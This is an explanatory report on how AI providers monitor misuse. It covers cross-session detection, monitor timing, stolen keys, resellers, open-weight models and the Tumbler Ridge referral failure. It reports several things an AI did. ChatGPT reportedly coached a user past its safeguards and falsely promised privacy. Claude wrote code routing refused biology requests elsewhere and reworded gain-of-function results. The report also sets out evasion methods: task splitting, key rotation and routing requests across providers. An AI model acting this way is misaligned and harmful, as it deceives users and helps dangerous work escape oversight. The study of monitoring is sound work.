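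Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, replace the general judgement of suspicion with a checklist. They first confirmed that splitting a harmful project across sessions works, testing nine models on two projects (a phishing kit and an incendiary device). They counted an attack as successful if it obtained at least half of the listed components. Attacks succeeded in 18.7% of runs when one prompt contained everything, 26% when the requests came one after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each request went to a fresh session. Two of the models were no more vulnerable to split requests than to whole ones.

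To use Magnet, experts list in advance the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only what the AI produced and marks which components the user obtained. The system then combines the marks:

inventory = session 1 OR session 2 OR … OR session n

Suppose that phishing requires a page that captures passwords, a deceptive email and a place to host the page. A user obtains the page on Monday and the email on Wednesday, then asks only about holidays on Friday. The user's inventory now contains two of the three components, so Magnet flags the user if the provider has set the threshold at two thirds. The holiday questions do not change the total, and neither would asking for the same email ten times.

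Magnet doesn't take users' stated purposes into account, so a cover story doesn't help them. But a security trainer who sends fake phishing emails to test a company's staff needs the same three components as a criminal. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem of dual use, although it does address task splitting.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives on 336 scenarios. They report Magnet's recall and a combined score, which imply a precision of about 95%.

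| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Judge the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet's checklist | 75.0% | about 95% |

Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions at all. Magnet leads the simpler memory by three percentage points, or a handful of cases. Magnet's advantage is clearer when a user floods the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the simpler memory and from 73% to 66% for Magnet.

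Precision would be far lower in ordinary traffic, where misuse is rare. If half of the test scenarios were harmful, the false positive rate was about 3.6%, which would mean roughly 4,800 false flags for every correct one on a service where 1 user in 100,000 is malicious. The real ratio may be lower, because some of the test material came from failed attacks, which look more suspicious than everyday conversations.

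Magnet is also limited by its checklists, because it can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and just two have been tested. Someone could write a checklist for guided rockets, and it might have exposed the group in Yemen. It is much harder to imagine one that would catch the Moscow procurement manager without also flagging every purchasing department that orders scientific instruments.

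### When a flag comes at the wrong moment

The tests so far measure whether a monitor eventually recognises a harmful project. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also measures when it does so. The Oxford researchers tested 17 monitor configurations on the benchmark's collection of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In many of the transcripts, the user is the victim of instructions hidden in emails or other material that the agent reads. In the task-splitting transcripts, the user divides a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests.

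The new measure uses a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the user's final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

In one transcript, for example, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects the passwords that come back, logs in to the accounts and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window for a flag to count therefore runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag at message 30 counts because the provider could still prevent the theft. Message 71 is too late because the data has already been sent, and message 1 is too early because nothing harmful has happened yet and stopping the agent would look arbitrary.

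The table gives results for split tasks with Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor. The researchers allowed each configuration to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| All the tasks so far, taken together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, in the light of everything before it | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
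| Quotations that a first model picks out as relevant | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

These monitors score very well on the usual measures, but even the best of them raised its first flag at a useful time in only half of the harmful transcripts. The configuration with the highest AUC had the worst timing of the four.

Almost all the misplaced flags came too early. Monitors often flagged preparatory steps, or the user's request just before the agent acted on it. When the researchers also counted flags up to four messages before the window, the scores of the five configurations they compared rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

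Flags that count as too early can still help investigators find malicious users. In the phishing transcript, an example would be a flag at message 14, when the agent drafts the email. The researchers looked closely at 21 early flags and found only one where the conversation up to that point contained nothing harmful. But an early flag comes with little evidence. A reviewer who opens the case straight away may see one odd request and close it, and a system that blocks automatically would interrupt someone who has done very little.

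With most models, monitor configurations that judged the agent's actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. That makes sense if a provider uses flags only to stop agents from causing harm. But the flags may also help a provider find malicious users, since a refused request may be the first sign of a user who will try again, as the attacker on the Mexican government did.

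Real traffic would be harder to monitor. A false positive rate of 10% is a hundred times the refusal rate that Anthropic used when it compared its classifiers. The researchers also picked the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test data, and choosing them beforehand lowered Gemma's scores on split tasks by about 12 points on average. A single model wrote all the agents' messages, and language models marked the message where each split-task window opened. When a second model checked 40 of these markings, it chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of cases.

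### What an account history costs

Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that providers will need information about accounts and institutions, and will have to retain data. For dual-use work, knowing who is asking can matter more than seeing many more messages. A question about viral genes is less suspicious from a vaccine laboratory with a public record than from an account that hides its location, although neither fact proves intent.

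Storage is the smaller cost. Brown and colleagues describe their method as relatively inexpensive because it keeps only a few requests per user and needs one extra call to a model. At two kilobytes per request, storing 30 requests for each of 1.2 billion users would take 72 terabytes, which is little for a large AI company. Full records of agents' work would take far more space, and the provider would have to keep them for as long as a patient user takes to finish a project. That could be weeks, as it was with the bird flu researcher's conversations.

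Privacy is the larger problem, because the provider would keep a file of the most alarming things each person has asked. Nearly everyone's file would contain innocent questions, such as a novelist's about poisons, a nurse's about overdoses, or a frightened person's about how stalkers track a phone. A leak or a government demand could expose all of it. Magnet's row of ones and zeros reveals less, but a reviewer would have to go back to the conversations to check whether a flag is justified. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against treating high AUC scores as proof that these systems are ready to control real traffic.

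If a tally can only grow, a curious person who uses the same account for five years may eventually collect every component on some list without ever having a harmful project. The provider could let entries expire, after a year for example, but that would help attackers who are willing to wait.

All of these methods also treat each account as one person. The Iranian spyware developer worked through free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user, so tallying each account separately would have split one project into 16 histories. In the smallpox case, the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so a tally would have combined their work and might have suggested a weapons project that none of them was pursuing.

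Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their defence depends on a stable identity, but argue that switching accounts takes money and effort and can itself look suspicious. However, in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies against attackers whose accounts the provider could not connect. No policy stopped the attacks while keeping wrongful blocks within the researchers' limits.

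A provider can also look for related work across accounts without knowing who owns them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar sessions from different users as they arrive. Once a group contains enough mildly suspicious sessions, a language model examines them together. In simulations, the monitor caught hacking projects spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than one that judged each session alone, and it added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused similar prompts on different accounts.

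The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The main tests mixed in 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, while a real service may have many thousands. Similar requests from different accounts are also normal. For example, students on the same course ask the same questions in the same week. Grouping by similarity can suggest that several accounts belong together, but confirming it requires outside evidence, such as a shared payment card or a verified identity. Stricter identity checks would supply that evidence, but they would also exclude some people who cannot prove who they are and link users' real names to records of any alarming questions they ask.

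## Who can use AI models out of the provider's sight?

Identity checks only work on people who deal with the provider directly. Others use false accounts, resellers or credentials stolen from paying customers, and some run a downloaded model on their own computers. The provider can still see what someone asks under a false name, but it can't see any use of a model on a private computer.

### False accounts by the thousand

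A provider still receives every request from an account opened under a false name, so its classifiers and probes work as usual. But the provider cannot tell who is behind the account or which other accounts the same person controls.

The best evidence of how many such accounts one organisation can run comes from AI companies that copied Claude. They used distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic says that seven Chinese labs covertly distilled Claude, which it does not offer in China. It gives totals for five of them:

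| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

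Anthropic competes with these companies, and the attributions are its own.

Volume alone would expose some of the accounts. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged about 850. But if Moonshot spread its traffic evenly over its 5,380 accounts, each one handled about 4,300 exchanges in up to three months, or roughly 50 a day. A busy programmer might also reach that number, so there would have been little reason to flag any account examined on its own. Bans were also slow to take effect. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

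Networks this large can be used for malicious requests as well as for copying a product, and people can use them without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One of these customers, who was probably linked to the Chinese military, supplied surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic could read the request, but it arrived through an account in Moonshot's network.

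Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. It can also demand proof of identity when an account shows signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve. These measures make false accounts more expensive, but criminals get past identity checks elsewhere. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that steals data for money, used automation to pass verification at online exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over their verified sessions.

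### Resellers and the virologists' platform

A reseller may obtain its access with stolen credentials and send many people's requests through one account. Many buyers probably want only a discount, or a model that the provider doesn't offer in their country, and a malicious buyer's requests are mixed in with theirs. In the smallpox case, one reseller account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

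People who buy access through resellers also take risks. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold cheap access to "Claude" but gave customers a different model. It also stole its customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, ran a reseller through a shell company, and Anthropic thinks it did so to collect conversations for training. A reseller may therefore have a better record of malicious use than the provider, but little reason to share it.

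The first of Anthropic's five biology cases shows that an intermediary can hide a lot and that a ban may change little. In May 2026, the company's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, on the chikungunya virus's ability to spread and evade the immune system. Mosquitoes spread this virus, which can cause severe pain and fever for months and has no licensed treatment. Such research could help develop vaccines, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. Because chikungunya circulates naturally, a deliberate release would also be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak.

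The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request, so a provider that only wanted to prevent harmful answers could have stopped there. Anthropic investigated further because the application described civilian researchers but placed the work at a military institute. It found that such requests normally came through a platform built for life scientists. The platform served dozens of researchers in regions where Anthropic offers no service. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform disguised its users' locations and hid what they wrote by using a service with zero data retention.

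The platform's developers did their own work outside the zero-retention service, through resellers and false accounts, which probably explains how Anthropic learned so much about them. They described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. To improve the service for these customers, they had the platform send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

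Anthropic finished its investigation the same month. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the researchers' location, and told government authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The researchers could also still reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

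The developers then changed the software to send biology requests to more permissive models. They also added a test that failed if Claude received a request it would normally refuse. They described this to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code.

The chikungunya research also continued. Claude helped edit some of the results, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function instead of a gain. Anthropic is still banning accounts linked to the platform. The classifier worked in May, but the ban delayed the operator by only a few days. Once the platform sent sensitive requests elsewhere, the classifier could no longer flag them, and Anthropic lost the kind of signal that had started its investigation.

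### A month on stolen keys

Business software usually identifies itself to a model with an API key, a secret code sent with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Anthropic points out that this also hides the thief, because the activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. If monitoring relies on account history, this misuse can be harder to detect than misuse from a new false account, because the customer's history is genuine and innocent.

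GTG-50029 was a French-speaking hacktivist, a hacker with political motives, who worked alone in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist targeted European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. They searched public software packages for keys that owners had exposed by mistake, then rotated between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

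The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. One was a platform for managing political campaigns, where the hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Other stolen data covered party donors and student applicants, some of them minors. The hacktivist combined this material with tens of millions of rows of data, including records from earlier leaks, to create search services on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach with special software. Visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

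A provider can still catch such a user from the content of the requests. Anthropic eventually stopped this campaign, though it doesn't say how it first detected the hacktivist. A sudden change in how someone uses a key could also help, for instance if a shop's customer-service bot starts scanning other companies' networks. But rotating between keys makes the change in each key's use smaller, and blocking a key also cuts off its owner.

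Thieves can also go after new keys quickly. After GTG-50020 stole keys from one AI vendor, it began running its attacks on them, and a follow-on campaign attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The campaign's stated goal, which it did not achieve, was access to an unreleased Claude model. The keys in these cases came from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic's own systems, so the company depends on thousands of other businesses to keep their keys safe.

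### Customers who want no records

Under zero data retention, a provider can still check a request while the model is answering it. But investigators can't reread a conversation after a victim comes forward, compare sessions from different weeks, or search old traffic for a newly discovered attack method. According to *AI Advisory*, from the security company JetStream, Anthropic says it stores requests sent to its strongest models because it needs to compare many of them.

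Business customers also have good reasons to want providers to keep no records of their requests, which may contain patients' details, unreleased source code or clients' confidential legal information.

Anthropic changed its rules twice in 2026 as it tried to balance these interests. Under the June rules, it stored requests to its strongest models, and the models' answers, for at least 30 days. It then deleted them automatically unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. Customers with zero data retention could still use older Claude models without storage. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated. Anthropic said it would not train models on the stored data and would log each time a person viewed it.

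Businesses objected that they could not easily use the best models with sensitive information. In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026), this system will eventually give customers the privacy protections of zero data retention, which OpenAI had already adopted. Customers would keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers.

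Anthropic still stores data from these models for 30 days by default, despite the article's title. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says that Claude Fable 5.1 and similar models require this storage unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception, for example under the new system. A business with zero data retention can turn storage on for a single workspace to use them. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which also lists the newer Fable 5.2, says the rules apply wherever customers get these models, including on other companies' clouds.

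The rules therefore close part of the gap the virologists' platform used. A malicious user with a zero-retention account can still use older models without leaving a record. An exception for a trusted business also covers anyone who steals its key. Investigators can use records on a customer's own server only if they have access to them, and a customer that is a front for criminals would have a strong reason to alter those records.

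Thirty days is also short compared with some attacks. Gambit recovered the Mexican attacker's files about two months after the campaign began. A provider that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost its record of the first break-ins by then, unless it had already opened an investigation.

### Spreading the work over several companies

Even complete records cover only the provider's own models. The Mexican attacker and the Chinese dating studio both used several companies' models. They may not have done so to avoid detection, but the effect is the same as task splitting, because each company has records of only part of the activity.

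Some users choose a provider for its weaker safeguards. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable. Anthropic says its safeguards degraded the attempt so much that Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. If a provider protects only its newest model, some of these users may switch to its older ones.

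Software on the virologists' platform automatically chose which company's model received each request. Anthropic might then see only routine editing and programming, while a competitor received the sensitive questions without the context that made them suspicious. Companies can share evidence, and Anthropic told other AI companies about both the platform and the dating studio. But one of them has to notice something first, and none can see requests sent to a model on the user's own computer.

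### Models that run on private computers

Once others have downloaded an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that training has set, the developer cannot take them back. People who have the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

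Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Open weights also have benefits. A hospital can use them to analyse patient records on its own machines, without sending the records to an AI company. Zero data retention is meant to provide the same privacy. Researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work.

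Some use of open-weight models can still be monitored. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take up almost three terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has. Many people therefore use the largest models through a company that runs them, and that company can choose to monitor its users. People can run smaller models themselves. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year or less.

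In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far the leading open-weight models trail closed ones, which are available only through a provider. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

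| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | How far behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best US model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking and other cyber tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking and other cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

For malicious use, the cyber estimates are more relevant than the general ones. Epoch AI made its estimate before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may have shrunk since. Public benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. All these estimates compare open models with closed models available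 to the public or to testers, but AI companies may have stronger models they haven't released.

Because a developer cannot monitor a downloaded model, any safeguard has to be part of the model itself. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A user can't simply switch this safeguard off, but someone with enough skill and computing power could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

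The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test. Removing dangerous material would protect the public much better if every developer of strong open-weight models did it.

### Is it a gain if malicious users get weaker models?

A provider could reply that monitoring still helps if a malicious user leaves, because the user ends up with a weaker model. Anthropic makes a similar argument about the bird flu researcher, whom its classifiers kept from using its stronger models.

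Tests from July 2026 support this reply for the hardest hacking tasks. The British institute and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that it never produced an attack that let it run arbitrary code, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison shows what a user loses without full access to those models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports no verified solution from Kimi K3 on its hardest set of problems.

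But a weaker model can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker would probably succeed at least once in seven attempts. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Retrying costs little, however. AISI estimated that a full-length run of the same simulation cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

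An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 is more worrying because it involved real software. GLM-5.3 analyzed security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim. Epoch AI estimated that the model was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

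The gap should also be weighed against what attackers have already done with older models. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a month before the Mexican campaign began. By the summer of 2026, someone planning a similar campaign could have run a model of roughly that standard privately, without facing Claude's objections or risking a ban from the provider. Fraudsters and propagandists need the newest model even less, as the Chinese operators who used local models against Sanae Takaichi had already shown.

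Having to use a weaker open-weight model hinders malicious users mainly on tasks near the limit of what AI can do, and only until open-weight models catch up. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may help them catch up sooner. Anthropic found that it can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied conversations contain little about either subject, and the original model's safeguards do not transfer with those abilities.

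AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. It measured the gap at 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025, and at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026.

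## What happens after an account is flagged?

After a detector flags an account, the provider has to assess the flag and choose a response. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's procedure for suspected violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation, the messages around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which few cases reach. If OpenAI concludes there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police.

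The responses open to a provider differ in what they can prevent and in what a mistake costs.

| Response | What it can prevent | What it can't do | Cost to an innocent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an answer or end the chat | Help with that request | Stop the user from rewording it | A short interruption |
| Warn the user or pause the account | Misuse by people who are testing the limits | Stop someone determined | Some time without the service |
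| Ban the user | Further use of the known accounts | Stop a move to a new account or another model | Loss of the account and its contents |
| Tell other companies | The same misuse on their services | Work without details that identify the user | Loss of privacy, and perhaps of several accounts |
| Warn victims or relatives | Harm to people who can protect themselves | Help if the provider doesn't know whom to warn | Distress and damaged relationships |
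| Refer the user to the police | An attack in the physical world | Guarantee that the police will act | A police visit, a search or detention |

A flag may justify blocking an answer but not calling the police. OpenAI has been adding responses between these extremes. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it closes the teenager's account over violence.

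Banning an account hinders hackers who rely on an AI agent, but someone planning a shooting can carry it out without a chatbot. Preventing the shooting requires someone outside the company, such as a relative or a police officer, to intervene.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a lawsuit described by Michigan Public (2026), the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some recommended telling the police, but the company's leadership overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police.

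The company later said it had not identified credible or imminent planning. It also argued that intervening in such situations can distress young people and their families and may raise privacy concerns, Cheng and Jones reported for Reuters.

Van Rootselaar also used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it failed to connect this account to her. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) summarises what the US magazine Mother Jones reported about her conversations, without disclosing its sources. ChatGPT reportedly advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her requests as fictional or hypothetical. It reportedly also answered a question about using a shotgun in a classroom when she added the word "hypothetically". If this is accurate, she still got help from ChatGPT after the ban.

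On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and a sibling at home. She then killed five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the police once her identity was public, and only then discovered the second account.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa. On 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about the company's response. O'Leary (2026) said that OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a possible risk of imminent violence. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection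 of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the automated systems' thresholds.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. The new criteria can affect old cases only if someone reviews those cases again. In early March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, assured Solomon that the company would do this.

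Altman apologised to the town in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman that month. People who had been at the school filed another thirty complaints in September (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The provincial government is also suing.

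### What OpenAI knew and what only the police knew

An attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense, so reviewers could have read the conversations carefully, applied the company's rule correctly and still decided against a referral. In that case, the main mistake was the rule, which excluded from referral people who were dangerous but not yet ready to act.

The lawsuits suggest that the reviewers may also have misjudged the material they reviewed. In December 2026, newly unredacted complaints revealed more of the conversations. *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT in spring 2025 that she thought about carrying out "a mass casualty attack". In other exchanges, she allegedly said she had access to firearms, asked whether she should commit a shooting at West Edmonton Mall, and later wrote she was going to do it. She also discussed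 a high-rise building in Calgary.

These are the families' allegations, and it is unclear which exchanges the reviewers had read when they decided. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI closed the first account because she had asked about mass killings at a famous real mall. If the reviewers had seen a named target, access to guns and a statement of intent, the conclusion that there was no credible planning is hard to defend.

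The police had different information. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, British Columbia law professor Robert Diab writes that officers had made several mental-health calls to the home and that the shooter had gone to hospital involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized firearms from the household, but their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, successfully petitioned to get them back.

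| Evidence before the attack | OpenAI | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Violent fantasies and possible targets | In its records | Not from OpenAI |
| Access to firearms | In her messages, according to the lawsuits | Known from the earlier seizure |
| Mental-health crises | At most, what she told the chatbot | Known from calls to the home |
| Second ChatGPT account | In its records, but not connected to her | Not from OpenAI |

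A third company, Roblox, also had evidence, because Van Rootselaar had used its software to create a game that involved shooting other characters at a mall. The game had only seven visits, and Roblox removed it the day after the massacre, Cheng and Jones reported.

Eby said that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by warning the authorities. A referral would have given the police much stronger grounds for concern, because they could have compared the conversations with what they already knew about the household. But the police had already intervened more than once, and the guns were still returned to the home. Nobody can establish whether one more warning would have led to a different decision.

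ChatGPT also misled the user about who might see her conversations. According to the complaints, when she discussed attacking the mall, it told her, "I'm not calling the cops. I'm not turning you in," and said that she could tell it anything and no one would know. OpenAI's detectors and reviewers could read the conversations, and the company could refer her to the police. Such promises may lead users to reveal more, which helps investigators, but they also give innocent users a false idea of their privacy.

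### Arrests in Brazil and a count of 200

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that these referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. It supports this with links to two news reports, which Rijo (2026) examines in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

One case involved a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody. A release order on 13 August required him to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son.

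If the accusation is true, this referral worked as it should. OpenAI noticed a threat to a particular child, and the authorities separated the man from the child. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal, because they might show, for example, that the man was writing a story with ChatGPT or that the chatbot had encouraged him to go further.

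The other example is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which the local television station WPBF covered. If the case is typical, some of OpenAI's referrals concern repeated online harassment or threats against one person. Police may find these easier to act on than vague talk of a massacre because they know whom to protect.

The dates in the Brazilian case imply that police arrested the farmer around 20 June. OpenAI must therefore have referred him before the third quarter began, so he can't be one of the 200 or more people or cases in its count. His case is the company's best-documented success, but it provides no evidence about what happened after the referrals in that count.

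Rijo also notes that OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many concerned specific people rather than broader plots. OpenAI gave no figure for an earlier quarter. If the number has risen, the cause could be more violent users, better detectors or the looser criteria that OpenAI adopted after banning Van Rootselaar, and these would have different implications.

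To judge OpenAI's threshold for referring cases to police, outsiders would also need to know how many cases it investigated but did not refer, and what happened to the people in both groups. Police could report whether each referral revealed a real danger, which would give an estimate of precision, the share of referrals that did. Even then, an arrest would not prove that the person would have carried out an attack.

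More than 200 referrals in three months is a little over two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI reports suspected child sexual exploitation far more often. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, a US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The comparison gives some idea of how selective the violence referrals still are, although the two figures measure different things. US law requires providers to report child exploitation once they know of it, and an illegal image is usually easier to recognise than a genuine intention to kill.

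The same page lists 28 emergency requests that authorities made to OpenAI for user data during the period. This figure does not include warnings from the company.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. It plans to release the first in early 2027, covering July to December 2026. The company says the report will include anonymised examples and data on how well its safeguards work. It has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans and chats it ends automatically.

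### Should the law require companies to report threats?

US law allowed OpenAI to contact the police about Van Rootselaar but did not require it to. Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the Stored Communications Act generally bars communication providers from giving customers' data to the government. An exception allows disclosure if a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. Canadian law also permits emergency disclosures without requiring them. The US exception may limit how far a company can voluntarily lower its reporting threshold, because a disturbing conversation is not necessarily an emergency.

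Van Dort wants lawmakers to require companies to report serious threats, using the rules on child exploitation as a model. Companies would send flagged material to a tipline, where independent experts would decide whether to inform the police. The hardest decisions would then no longer fall to companies that have a commercial interest in the outcome. She acknowledges that this might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent, but argues that it would at least ensure a report when the danger is clear.

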